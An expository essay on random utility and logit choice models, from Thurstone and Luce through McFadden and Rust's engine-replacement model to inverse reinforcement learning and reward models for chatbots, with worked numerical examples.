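The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), considered a judge who compares the same two specimens of handwriting many times. Each specimen gives him an impression of excellence that varies from one occasion to the next, and he prefers whichever specimen seems better at that moment. Suppose the impressions follow normal distributions with means S₁ and S₂, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and correlation r. Then

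S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂),

where x₁₂ is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the proportion of times specimen 1 wins. A proportion of 50% gives x₁₂ = 0, and 84% gives about 1. Economists now call this a *random utility model*, because the chooser takes the option with the highest utility plus a random term.

The formula contains no physical measurement. Thurstone pointed out in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that it therefore also applies to values, for which there is no objective standard of a correct judgment.

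Thurstone's full equation always has more unknowns than observed proportions if each pair of specimens has its own correlation. If all pairs share one correlation, n specimens give 2n − 1 unknowns and n(n − 1)/2 proportions, so the judge must compare at least five specimens. Thurstone's simplest version, Case V, assumes no correlation and equal noise for every specimen, which gives S₁ − S₂ = √2 x₁₂ in units of that noise. He recommended it only for rather coarse measurement.

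Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* shows that two differences can be noticed equally often without being the same size, if some specimens are judged more noisily than others. Suppose the standard deviation of impressions is 1.5 times as large for specimen B as for A, and 1.5 times as large for C as for B. If B lies one of A's standard deviations above A, and C lies one of B's above B, then B beats A 71% of the time and C beats B equally often. But the distance from B to C is 1.5 times the distance from A to B. Anyone who assumed equal noise would conclude that the distances were equal.

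Thurstone defined the scale as the spacing that makes the impressions of a specimen normally distributed, so he did not regard normality as an assumption. He saw that this definition could fail, since a spacing that works for one specimen might not work for its neighbours, and he wanted experimenters to test for this.

### How the scale depends on the link

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a simpler formula for comparisons. Each option has a positive strength v, and A beats B with probability v(A) / (v(A) + v(B)). If we call the logarithm of the strength utility, this becomes

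P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B))),

which is logit choice for two options. The log-odds, that is, the logarithm of P/(1 − P), equal the difference in utility.

If the chooser with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C follows this formula, an observer can see how often she picks A over B and A over C, then convert those probabilities back into distances between utilities, using either the correct link function or one based on the normal distribution.

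| Choice | Probability | Distance with a logit link | Distance with a normal link |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.731 | 1 | 0.616 |
| A over C | 0.881 | 2 | 1.179 |

The normal link puts C 1.91 times as far below A as B is, instead of twice as far. No positive affine transformation can remove this discrepancy. Both links give the same ranking, but the cardinal scale depends on which link the observer assumes.

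More data can show that the normal link is wrong. Suppose she picks A over B with probability 0.731, and B over C with the same probability. Under a normal link, each of those distances is 0.616, so the distance from A to C is 1.232 and she should pick A over C with probability 0.891. The true probability is 0.881, which corresponds to a distance of 1.179. The observer would need about 9,000 comparisons of each pair to be reasonably sure of so small a gap.

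The economist Gérard Debreu asked when choice probabilities determine a cardinal utility without any assumption about the shape of the link. His main condition in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958) is that, for any four options,

P(a over b) ≥ P(c over d) exactly when P(a over c) ≥ P(b over d).

If larger differences in utility always give larger probabilities, the left side means that u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d). Swapping u(b) and u(c) gives u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d), which is the right side. Debreu also assumed enough options that every intermediate probability occurs for some option. Under these conditions, there is a utility whose differences are ordered the same way as the probabilities, and it is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

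In our example, she picks A over B as often as B over C, so B lies halfway between A and C whatever the shape of the link. A few options are rarely spaced this evenly, and when they aren't, the shape of the link matters. Debreu's condition also requires the same link for every pair, which Thurstone's unequal noise rules out.

In *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (reissued in 2013), Debreu used the same theorem to derive cardinal utility from preferences between gambles and from choice probabilities. The two methods may give different numbers for the same person, because her preferences between gambles also depend on her attitude to risk, while her choice probabilities depend on how easily she confuses the options.

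### Luce's axiom and Gumbel noise

In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the *choice axiom*, which requires the odds of choosing A over B to stay the same whatever other options are available. Economists call this property *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

Suppose C has a strength of 1 and every other option has a strength equal to its odds against C. Since the odds do not change with the menu, the probability of choosing an option from a menu of any size is its strength divided by the total strength of the options on that menu. For the chooser above, A has a strength of 7.39 and B has a strength of 2.72. From the full menu she takes A 66.5% of the time, B 24.5% and C 9.0%, and A remains 2.72 times as likely as B.

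*Some Asymptotic Properties of Luce's Beta Learning Model* notes that the strengths form a ratio scale, so multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Utilities are the logarithms of the strengths, so for them this means adding a constant. Utilities derived from gambles can also be stretched, but these can't, because their unit is the amount of noise. A person with fitted utilities of 4, 2 and 0 may therefore care twice as much about the options as one with 2, 1 and 0, or may care equally and choose with half as much noise.

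Luce's formula also follows from a random utility model like Thurstone's, with a different kind of noise. The *Gumbel distribution*, which statisticians use for the largest of many random draws, has P(ε ≤ t) = exp(−e^−t). Add independent Gumbel noise to each utility uᵢ. The probability density for option i to reach a total of t is

e^(uᵢ − t) exp(−e^(uᵢ − t)),

and the probability that another option j stays below t is exp(−e^(uⱼ − t)). Option i wins at t if it reaches t and all the others stay below. Multiplying these terms and writing S for the sum of e^uⱼ over the whole menu, including i, gives

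e^uᵢ e^−t exp(−S e^−t).

To allow for every possible t, substitute w = e^−t and integrate:

P(i) = e^uᵢ ∫₀^∞ e^(−Sw) dw = e^uᵢ / S.

This is logit choice. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) state in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that it is the only random utility model that satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The randomness may also be deliberate. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe a chooser who sets her own choice probabilities π. She maximises expected utility minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π departs from some default probabilities π⁰. Her optimal π(a) is proportional to π⁰(a) e^(u(a)/β). With equal default probabilities and β = 1, this is logit choice again. An observer therefore cannot tell from logit choices whether someone's tastes fluctuate or she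 prefers to stay close to her habits.

### Cycles and what they rule out

Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, dropped every assumption about the shape of the noise. In their model, each time a person chooses, their complete ranking of the options is drawn at random from a fixed distribution. *On ordinal utility* traces the random utility model to this work and describes the model as a probabilistic version of ordinal theory, although economists later used its cardinal numbers.

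Even this loose model has testable consequences. For three options, they include

P(A from {A, B}) − P(A from {A, B, C}) ≥ 0

1 − P(A from {A, B}) − P(A from {A, C}) + P(A from {A, B, C}) ≥ 0.

The upper expression is the probability that she ranks C first, A second and B third, because adding C takes a choice away from A only under that ranking. The lower expression is the probability that she ranks A last. For our chooser, the two probabilities are 0.066 and 0.053. In 1978 Jean-Claude Falmagne proved that such inequalities, extended to menus of every size, are also sufficient for a random ranking to fit the choice probabilities.

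People sometimes choose in ways that no probability distribution over rankings can produce. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found in 1982 that adding an option plainly worse than A, but not plainly worse than B, can make people choose A more often.

Comparisons of pairs give a weaker test. A ranking can satisfy at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 2.

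The psychologist Tversky (1969) reported in *Intransitivity of Preferences* that some people choose in consistent and predictable cycles. Such cycles can arise if someone follows a simple rule of taking the larger prize when the chances of winning differ by less than ten percentage points, and the better chance otherwise. She prefers a 50% chance of $100 to a 58% chance of $92, and the 58% chance of $92 to a 66% chance of $84. But she prefers the 66% chance of $84 to the 50% chance of $100, because those chances differ by 16 points.

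Tversky ran his main experiment on eight people who had chosen most intransitively in a pre-test, and not all of them chose intransitively again. *Risky decision making* raises a more basic objection, that a mixture of transitive preferences can look intransitive. Suppose someone ranks three gambles XYZ a third of the time, YZX another third and ZXY the rest. She then picks X over Y two-thirds of the time, and does the same for Y over Z and Z over X. These probabilities add up to 2, even though her preferences are transitive at every moment.

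Butler and Pogrebna (2016) give stronger evidence in *Predictably intransitive preferences*. They designed lotteries around a mathematical paradox. Three lotteries, each with equally likely prizes, can illustrate it.

| Lottery | Prizes in dollars | Beats |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 4, 9 | Y, with probability 5/9 |
| Y | 1, 6, 8 | Z, with probability 5/9 |
| Z | 3, 5, 7 | X, with probability 5/9 |

The three lotteries each pay $5 on average, but someone who always takes whichever of two is more likely to pay the larger prize will choose in a cycle. Butler and Pogrebna found that cycles could be the most common pattern with lotteries of this type, even after considering random but transitive choice as an explanation. They designed their lotteries to provoke cycles, so the result does not show how often people choose in cycles elsewhere.

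### When comparisons fit a reward function

Fitting one reward function with a logit link demands more than fitting a distribution over rankings. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study this for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. Take three answers and add up the log-odds of A over B, B over C, and C over A. If a reward function r fits, the sum is

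[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0.

Any other sum rules out a reward function. In their example each probability is 2/3, so the sum is 3 log 2, or about 2.08. The person with changing rankings has these probabilities. A random utility model therefore fits her choices, but no single reward function with a logit link does. A group of people who disagree can also produce these probabilities.

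Conversely, if the sum is zero for every three answers, we can define a reward function by choosing one answer as a reference and setting each answer's reward to its log-odds of being preferred to the reference. The difference between any two rewards then equals the log-odds for that pair. So, as long as no probability is 0 or 1, comparisons fit a reward function with a logit link exactly when all these sums are zero.

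The log-odds around a loop of three options can sum to something other than zero even when the preferences contain no cycle. Under a logit model, if A beats B with probability 0.731 and B beats C with the same probability, A must beat C with probability 0.881. If A instead beat C with probability 0.95, no reward function would fit with a logit link, though one might fit with a different link.

Dong and colleagues also split a reward model's excess loss into two parts, one from answers the model cannot distinguish and one from comparisons that no reward function can fit. As the representation of the answers becomes more detailed, their lower bound on the first part falls and their lower bound on the second rises. In experiments on synthetic and real preferences, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A more detailed representation can express every reward function that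 a coarser one can, so with unlimited data and perfect fitting over all those functions, adding detail could not make the best total worse. The disadvantage in the experiments therefore presumably comes from limited data or imperfect training.

### McFadden's travellers

Luce's strengths cover only options that people have already chosen among. In *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972, published 1974), the economist Daniel McFadden made utility depend on measurable features of each option, which lets economists predict demand for an option that does not exist yet.

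Suppose a commuter's utility is −0.04 for each minute of travel and −0.20 for each euro. A bus that takes 30 minutes and costs €2 has a utility of −1.6, and a car that takes 20 minutes and costs €5 has a utility of −1.8. A logit model then predicts that the bus will get 55% of trips. If the city builds a tram that takes 20 minutes and costs €3, its utility is −1.4, and the predicted shares become 40% for the tram, 33% for the bus and 27% for the car.

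In practice the economist estimates the two weights by finding the values that make the observed choices most probable. The ratio of the weights does not depend on the unit of noise, so in this example one euro is worth five minutes however erratic the commuter is. Reward models for chatbots use the same method with a neural network in place of the weighted sum. Zeng and colleagues note that the reward is unique only after one fixes its value for a reference answer.

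McFadden warned in *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) that one can use, or misuse, the formula without any theory of choice behind it. This matters in the tram example, where the formula predicts that the tram takes about two fifths of the bus's trips and the same fraction of the car's. Since a tram is much more like a bus than a car, one would expect it to take a larger fraction from the bus.

In the best-known example, an extreme case, a commuter takes the car half the time and a red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. She doesn't care about colour, so she should still take the car half the time and each bus a quarter of the time. Under Luce's axiom, though, the odds of car to red bus must stay at one to one. The two buses are equally likely, so each of the three options gets a third, and the share of bus trips rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Debreu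 made this objection in 1960 using two recordings of the same piece of music, and the bus version came later.

### Options that share their noise

The error is giving each bus its own independent noise. On a day when the red bus seems attractive, the blue one does too. In *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, Wise and Hausman (1978) called independence of irrelevant alternatives "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and offered a practical way to estimate a model with normal noise and correlated utilities. Their model restored the correlation that Thurstone had dropped from his simpler cases.

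Correlation also affects comparisons of two options. When similar options share most of their noise, the shared noise cancels out, and the choice depends on the few details in which they differ. With normal noise of equal variance, a correlation of ρ multiplies the effect of a utility gap by 1/√(1 − ρ). If the better option is chosen 60% of the time under independent noise, the same utility gap leads to it being chosen 69% of the time when the correlation is 0.75.

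Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that comparisons of pairs cannot reveal these correlations. For any model with normal noise and at least three options, infinitely many others give the same probabilities for every pair. The commuter, for example, is indifferent on average between the car, the red bus and the blue bus, so she chooses each option in a pair half the time, whether the buses share all their noise or none of it. The two cases differ only in how often she chooses each option when all three are available.

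Cherapanamjeri and colleagues showed that, in general, choices of the best of three options determine the means and all the correlations of the utilities, except for the unit and any random amount added equally to every utility. Their argument works because these choices determine how often each ranking of the three occurs. The probability that someone ranks i over j over k equals the probability that j beats k, minus the probability that j beats both i and k. Most data for reward models consist of pairs, so a developer who wants to learn these correlations from choices alone has to collect different data.

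### Near-copies in Chatbot Arena

One can still test for the effect of similarity with pairs if one decides beforehand which options count as similar. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, did this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous answers from two language models. Its ranking gives each model a single Bradley-Terry score. Bakshi and colleagues labelled each pair of models by how closely the two are related before looking at any votes, and fitted

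log-odds of i over j = k (sᵢ − sⱼ),

where s is a model's score and k is 1 for unrelated models. If Bradley-Terry is right, k should be 1 for relatives as well.

| Relation | k, votes from 2023–24 | 95% interval | k, votes from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.17 |

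The earlier data contain 1.8 million votes on 129 models. Llama 3 70B, for example, beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. The 2025 data, with 136,000 votes on 53 newer models, clearly depart from Bradley-Terry only when the three relations are taken together.

The size of the effect depends on how ties are counted. Voters declared a tie in 44% of comparisons between versions of one model and 35% of those between unrelated models. The main analysis leaves ties out. When Bakshi and colleagues counted each tie as half a win, as the Arena does, k for versions fell from 1.37 to 1.19 but stayed above 1. Timing seems a less likely explanation, since unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a k of 0.99.

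This hardly affects the ranking of models, because about 89% of votes compare unrelated models. Correcting for related models left the order almost unchanged. It matters more to a lab that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one, since the scores put the log-odds between related models about 9% too close to zero. About 260 direct votes between the two versions would measure the win rate to within three percentage points.

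Arena voters see only two answers at a time, so their votes can't be used to test Luce's axiom on larger menus. Bakshi and colleagues therefore had four language models judge sets of two or three answers, 138,400 times in all. Some menus contained an answer, its near-copy and an outsider. In others, an unrelated answer of similar strength replaced the near-copy. Under Luce's axiom, the odds of the outsider against the original answer should be the same in both. With the near-copy present, the log-odds shifted towards the outsider by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). In the bus example, adding the blue bus should shift them by log 2, or 0.69.

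Much of this small shift may arise because related models tend to do well on the same prompts, which can move the pooled odds even if the judges obey Luce's axiom on every prompt. Within prompts, the average shift was only 0.03, with an interval that includes zero, though two of the four judges showed a clear effect.

This matters for reward models because they score an answer to a particular prompt, whereas the Arena scores a model across all prompts. Developers often train reward models on two answers from the same model, which are among the most similar pairs. In human comparisons of text summaries, Bakshi and colleagues estimated a k of 1.17 for such pairs, with an interval from 1.08 to 1.24. However, the training portion of those data alone does not show the effect.

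## Reward from sequential behaviour, 1987 to 2010

McFadden's commuter picks a bus or a car, and her choice doesn't affect tomorrow's options. Someone who puts off replacing a worn engine saves money now but accepts a higher risk of a breakdown later, so the decision is evidence of how she weighs the savings against the risk. In the 1980s, economists worked out how to infer rewards from such decisions. Computer scientists took up the problem independently around 2000, and by 2010 they had reached the same equations.

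### Harold Zurcher's engines

Harold Zurcher managed maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month he decided whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, the economist John Rust (1987) used ten years of Zurcher's records on 104 buses to infer the costs behind these decisions. He called this the "inverse" of the usual problem in operations research, which is finding the best policy when the costs are known.

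The state in Rust's model is the mileage x since the last replacement, and the rewards are

keep the engine: −c(x)
replace it: −RC − c(0)

where RC is the cost of a replacement and c(x) is the monthly cost of running an engine with mileage x. Besides fuel, maintenance and insurance, c(x) includes what Zurcher thinks breakdowns cost the company in lost goodwill. No accounts show that last item. Rust had no data on breakdowns or maintenance costs either, so he could estimate only the total.

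Zurcher replaced engines at anything from 82,400 to 387,300 miles. If mileage were all that mattered, the best policy would be to replace every engine of a given type at the same mileage. Rust considered it inconsistent to explain the variation as random departures from such a threshold, because the model would then assume both that Zurcher optimises and that he randomly fails to.

Rust assumed instead that Zurcher notices things that aren't in the records, such as the sound of an engine. Each month, each action gets a private shock, which Zurcher knows before he decides. He always takes the best action given these shocks, but his choices look random to an observer who can't see the shocks.

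Rust fixed the monthly discount factor at 0.9999 instead of estimating it. For comparison, he also set it to 0, which describes a superintendent who ignores everything after the current month. The far-sighted model fitted the data better. A short-sighted Zurcher could produce a similar pattern of replacements, but only if running costs rose much faster with mileage, since one month's savings would have to justify the whole cost of an engine. The estimated costs therefore depend on the assumed discount factor. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, resolved some discrepancies in how researchers had processed the data and replicated Rust's 12 sets of estimates and six tests of short-sightedness.

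As in any logit model, the costs are estimated in units of the noise. To convert them to dollars, Rust used the actual price of a replacement, which averaged $9,499 for the newer buses and $7,513 for the older ones. Zurcher replaced the newer buses' engines 57,600 miles earlier on average, although each replacement cost about 25% more. Rust inferred that the newer buses' running costs rose faster.

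### The soft Bellman equation

Zurcher knows this month's shocks but not next month's, so he has to work out what each state will be worth on average. Let Q(s, a) be the long-run value of action a in state s, leaving out the current shock, and let V(s) be the expected value of state s before the shocks arrive. Then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and p is their probability. He takes the action with the highest total of Q(s, a) and its shock, and V(s) is the expected value of that highest total.

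Rust gave the shocks the Gumbel distribution, as in the derivation of logit choice for a single decision. The probability that every total stays below t is then

exp(−S e^−t), where S = Σ e^Q(s, a),

which is again a Gumbel distribution, moved up by log S. The standard Gumbel distribution has a mean of 0.577, so Rust subtracted 0.577 from every shock to make them average zero. The expected highest total is then exactly log S, and

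V(s) = log Σ e^Q(s, a).

Together, the formulas for Q and V make up the *soft Bellman equation*. The ordinary Bellman equation has the largest Q(s, a) in place of the logarithm. The probability of each action is

π(a | s) = e^Q(s, a) / S = e^(Q(s, a) − V(s)),

so the agent chooses by logit on long-run values.

Suppose the courier has private shocks too. He has only one action at u, so V(u) = 2, Q(s, x) = 2 and Q(s, y) = 1, and he takes x with probability 0.731. His V(s) is log(e² + e), or 2.31. This is more than the 2 he would average by always taking x, because he takes y only on days when the shocks make it the better choice.

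Now suppose two customers are waiting at u, each worth 2, and he has time for only one. V(u) rises to log(2e²), or 2.69, because he can serve whichever customer suits him that day. The probability of x rises to 0.845, although neither customer is worth more than the original one.

The derivation requires this month's shocks to be independent of next month's, given the recorded state. This is a strong assumption, as Rust conceded, since an engine that sounds bad one month will probably still sound bad the next.

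Rust estimated the costs with two nested loops. The inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for a trial set of costs, and the outer loop adjusts the costs to make Zurcher's recorded decisions more probable. Each trial took about four minutes on an IBM PC.

### Hotz and Miller's shortcut

In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid solving the model again for every trial. Dividing one choice probability by another and taking the logarithm gives

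log(π(a | s) / π(b | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b),

so the frequencies of choices directly reveal differences in long-run value. If the courier takes x on 73.1% of days, x must be worth 1 more than y to him in the long run.

An economist can also use frequencies to calculate the average shock of a chosen action, which is −log π(a | s). For the courier this is 0.31 for x and 1.31 for y. The rarer action has the higher average because he takes it only when its shock is unusually favourable. With these averages and the transition probabilities, the economist can solve a system of linear equations for the value of continuing with the observed policy. Rawat and Rust explain that if the reward is a weighted sum of K known features, the economist needs to solve only K + 1 such systems, once each. An ordinary logit model then gives the weights.

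The disadvantage is that errors in the frequencies carry over to the rewards. If nobody ever took some action in a state, the logarithm of that action's frequency is undefined, so the economist has to smooth the frequencies first. In 2002 Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira proposed using the fitted model to compute better choice probabilities, refitting the model with them, and repeating these steps. If this process converges, it gives the same estimates as maximising the probability of the observed choices with Rust's nested loops.

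Since the frequencies reveal only differences in value, the economist must also already know the reward of one action in each state. If we know that y is worth 1, we can infer that going to u is worth 2 in total, but not how much of this comes from x and how much from the delivery. Some applications have a natural candidate for the known action. Rawat and Rust describe work on readers of serial fiction by Lee, Sudhir and Wang, who assume that stopping, which a reader can do at any episode, has a reward of zero. If such an assumption is wrong, the model still fits the observed choices perfectly, but it may mispredict behaviour in new circumstances.

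Field experiments can test these predictions. In 2006 Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin estimated a model of this kind using only the control group of an experiment, and it accurately predicted how the treatment changed behaviour in the treated group.

### Rewards that make a policy optimal

In 1964 the engineer Rudolf Kalman had already posed an inverse problem, asking when a given rule for controlling a linear system minimises some quadratic cost. Consider a driver who has drifted a distance d from the centre of her lane and moves back at speed v. If the cost per second is qd² + v², her best speed is √q times d. An observer who sees her move back at speed kd can infer that q = k². This determines only the ratio of the two cost weights, since doubling both would leave her best speed the same. If she steers away from the centre, no positive q fits her behaviour.

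Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave a general condition for MDPs with finitely many states in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Suppose that the reward depends only on the state and that the expert always takes action 1. Let R list the rewards of all states, and let P₁ and Pₐ be the tables of transition probabilities under action 1 and under some other action a. The values of the states under the expert's policy are V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. As the slides of Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive, the current reward is the same whatever the expert does, so action 1 is optimal if it leads to next states that are at least as valuable on average. This means that P₁V ≥ PₐV in every state, or

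(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

The condition is linear in R, so a computer can easily search the rewards that satisfy it. R = 0 always satisfies it, and multiplying a solution by a positive number or adding two solutions gives another solution. For the courier, whose rewards depend on actions, the analogous condition is that the reward for x plus the reward for the delivery at u is at least the reward for y.

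To choose among the solutions, Ng and Russell looked for rewards that make the expert's actions better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible, with a penalty for large rewards. For the courier, limiting rewards to between −1 and 1 and using a small penalty gives 1 for x, 1 for the delivery and −1 for y. The size of the gap, 3, comes from the limits we set, so he may in fact like the short trip almost as much.

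Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a machine may not need the true reward to perform as well as the expert. They assumed the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as deliveries made and kilometres driven. The expected return is then the same weighted sum of the expected feature totals. If the machine averages as many deliveries and kilometres as the expert, it earns the same expected return whatever the weights are. But this guarantee covers only the environment in which the totals match, and it fails if the expert also cares about something that isn't among the features.

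### Demonstrations with noise

Suppose a courier takes x on nine days in ten and y on the tenth. If we assume he never makes mistakes, the only rewards that fit his behaviour make him indifferent between x and y, so the assumption discards the evidence that he usually prefers x. Ramachandran and Amir addressed this problem in 2007 with a Bayesian form of inverse reinforcement learning. They put a prior distribution over reward functions and updated it on the expert's actions, assuming that he chooses by a logit rule on the actions' long-run values.

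Their long-run values came from the ordinary Bellman equation, so the expert randomly departs from the best action but plans as if he never will. Rust had objected to this inconsistency in 1987. When two customers are waiting at u, the second adds nothing to the long-run value under the ordinary equation, and the courier takes x with probability 0.731. Under the soft Bellman equation, the probability is 0.845.

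Brian Ziebart and colleagues took another approach in 2008. Many patterns of behaviour match the expert's feature totals, and they chose the one with the most *entropy*, a measure of randomness, so as to assume as little as possible beyond the data. When actions have certain outcomes, the result is that

P(trajectory) is proportional to e^(return of the trajectory).

This is a logit model in which the options are whole trips. The soft Bellman equation gives the same formula under these conditions if there is no discounting. Each Q contains the V of the next state, so multiplying the choice probabilities e^(Q − V) along a trip cancels every V except the first and leaves e^(return − V(s₀)).

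The method fits the weights by comparing the expert's feature totals with the model's. If the courier goes to u on 90% of days, the model with rewards of 1 for y and 2 for the delivery predicts too few deliveries. The method therefore raises the reward for the delivery to 3.2, where the model also predicts 90%. These rewards also make the observed behaviour most probable, so the method amounts to maximum likelihood, as in econometrics.

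Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles. On held-out trips, the predicted route shared an average of 79% of its length with the driver's actual route. Predicting the fastest route gave 72%, so most of this accuracy did not require learning preferences. One weakness is that the formula treats two routes that differ by a single side street as separate options, like the red and blue buses.

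### Roads that may flood

The 2008 method has a flaw when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the road to u floods with probability one half, leaving the courier with nothing. Both x and y then have an expected return of 1, so he should take each half the time. The method instead weights each trajectory by e^(return) times the probability of the chance events in it.

| Trajectory | Return | Probability of the luck | Weight |
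|---|---|---|---|
| x, dry road | 2 | 0.5 | 3.69 |
| x, flooded road | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| y | 1 | 1 | 2.72 |

Taking x has 61% of the total weight. The calculation also implies that the road is dry on 88% of the days when he takes x, as if he could influence the weather. An observer who used this method would expect people to take more risks than their rewards justify.

In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues replaced the entropy of whole trajectories with *causal entropy*, which measures only the randomness in the agent's choices, given what has happened so far. This method keeps the environment's true probabilities, and the courier now takes x half the time. When outcomes are certain, the two versions give the same result.

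### The same equations from both sides

Maximising causal entropy while matching the expert's feature totals gives each feature a Lagrange multiplier, and these multipliers act as the weights in a reward function. The resulting policy maximises expected return plus an entropy bonus at each step, so it is the *soft-optimal policy* for that reward. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that it is also the policy of Rust's agent with private shocks.

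In state s, the agent with the entropy bonus chooses probabilities q(a) to maximise

Σ q(a) Q(s, a) − Σ q(a) log q(a),

where the second term is the entropy and Q(s, a) is again the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The probabilities must add up to 1, so we add a multiplier η and set the derivative with respect to each q(a) to zero:

Q(s, a) − log q(a) − 1 − η = 0.

Each q(a) is therefore proportional to e^Q(s, a). Dividing by the total S gives logit choice, with log q(a) = Q(s, a) − log S. Substituting this into the objective cancels every Q and leaves log S. The value of the state is thus

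V(s) = log Σ e^Q(s, a),

exactly as with private shocks. With γ below 1, these equations have only one solution. The same rewards therefore produce the same long-run values, policy and distribution of trajectories in both models, and no amount of data on states and actions can tell them apart.

The amount of noise has to match too, so shocks σ times as large correspond to an entropy bonus σ times as large. The shocks must also average zero. Kang shows that in a task that never ends, any other average only adds a constant to every value and leaves the policy unchanged. But the courier's trips end, so a positive average would favour the longer trip, on which he collects one more shock.

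### Tastes, mistakes or a liking for randomness

The courier's V(s) of 2.31 is the sum of his expected return, 1.73, and another term, 0.58. This term is the average shock of the action he takes in the model with private shocks, and the entropy of his policy in the maximum entropy model. Ramachandran and Amir's model treats departures from x as mistakes. It predicts the same choices when there is only one customer at u, but it does not add the 0.58 to the value.

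These interpretations disagree about whether a machine that always takes x would help him. The machine gets a return of 2.

| Why he sometimes takes y | Value of his own choices | Change with the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Private shocks | 2.31 | −0.31 |
| A liking for randomness | 2.31 | −0.31 |
| Mistakes | 1.73 | +0.27 |

Knowing the reward function exactly would not settle this, because all three rows have the same one.

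The entropy bonus is a sensible way to keep a learning machine from settling on one action too early, but it is harder to defend as a description of people. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy, and they point to *rational inattention* as an alternative. In a 2015 model by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay, a person who does not know exactly what her options are worth first decides how much to find out, and the effort this takes is measured by entropy. Her choices are random because finding out more isn't worth the effort, and they follow a logit formula in which each option also has a weight that depends on how attractive it looked before she learned anything.

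This model covers a single decision. In a series of decisions, a person can use what she learned from one when she makes the next, so the state would have to include her beliefs. Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2020) applied the idea to comments on YouTube. They tested whether the comments fit a reward function together with a cost of attention, and estimated both.

### Axioms for soft-optimal policies

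The soft Bellman equation seems to break von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, under which a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes. If the courier goes to u with probability 0.731 and takes the short trip otherwise, the average is 1.73, but the soft Bellman equation gives 2.31. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) resolves this by applying independence only to randomness in the environment, not to the agent's own choices. An agent who makes the choice herself has more than a gamble, because she could still choose differently.

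Pitis applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms to fixed plans in a random environment, together with a consistency condition over time, which gives rewards and discount factors. Three further conditions govern choice:

- The odds of one action against another depend only on the difference between their long-run values.
- The probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were unavailable.
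- Better actions have higher probabilities, and improving an action never makes the agent worse off.

With at least three actions, the agent satisfies all the axioms exactly when she follows a soft-optimal policy with an entropy bonus of some size. The logit formula comes from the first condition. The odds of A against C must equal the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C, while the difference in value between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C. An increasing function that turns sums into products must be exponential.

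The second condition gives the entropy bonus. It implies that removing an action the agent chooses with probability p lowers the state's value by −log(1 − p), in units of noise. The courier chooses x with probability 0.731, so removing x lowers V(s) by −log(1 − 0.731) = 1.31, from 2.31 to 1.

Much depends on this second condition, which Pitis calls a strong assumption. The axioms also rest on the assumption that being able to choose has value. Suppose the courier can go either to a place with one customer worth 4 or to one with ten identical customers worth 2 each, and can serve only one customer in either place. Under the soft Bellman equation, the second place has a value of 2 + log 10, or about 4.3, so it ranks higher. With private shocks, this ranking is reasonable if he has separate feelings about each of the ten customers, but it is a mistake if they are interchangeable to him.

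Pitis offers the axioms as a guide to designing agents and does not claim that people satisfy them. The axioms also do not single out the logit link that reward models use, because with only two options, any increasing function of the difference in value satisfies the first condition.

### From 104 buses to Google Maps

Ziebart's algorithm has to solve the soft Bellman equation each time it adjusts the weights, as Rust's does for every trial set of costs. This limited early applications to problems with a manageable number of states. In 2016 Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network and estimated the adjustments from sampled trajectories, which made the method practical for robots with continuous movements.

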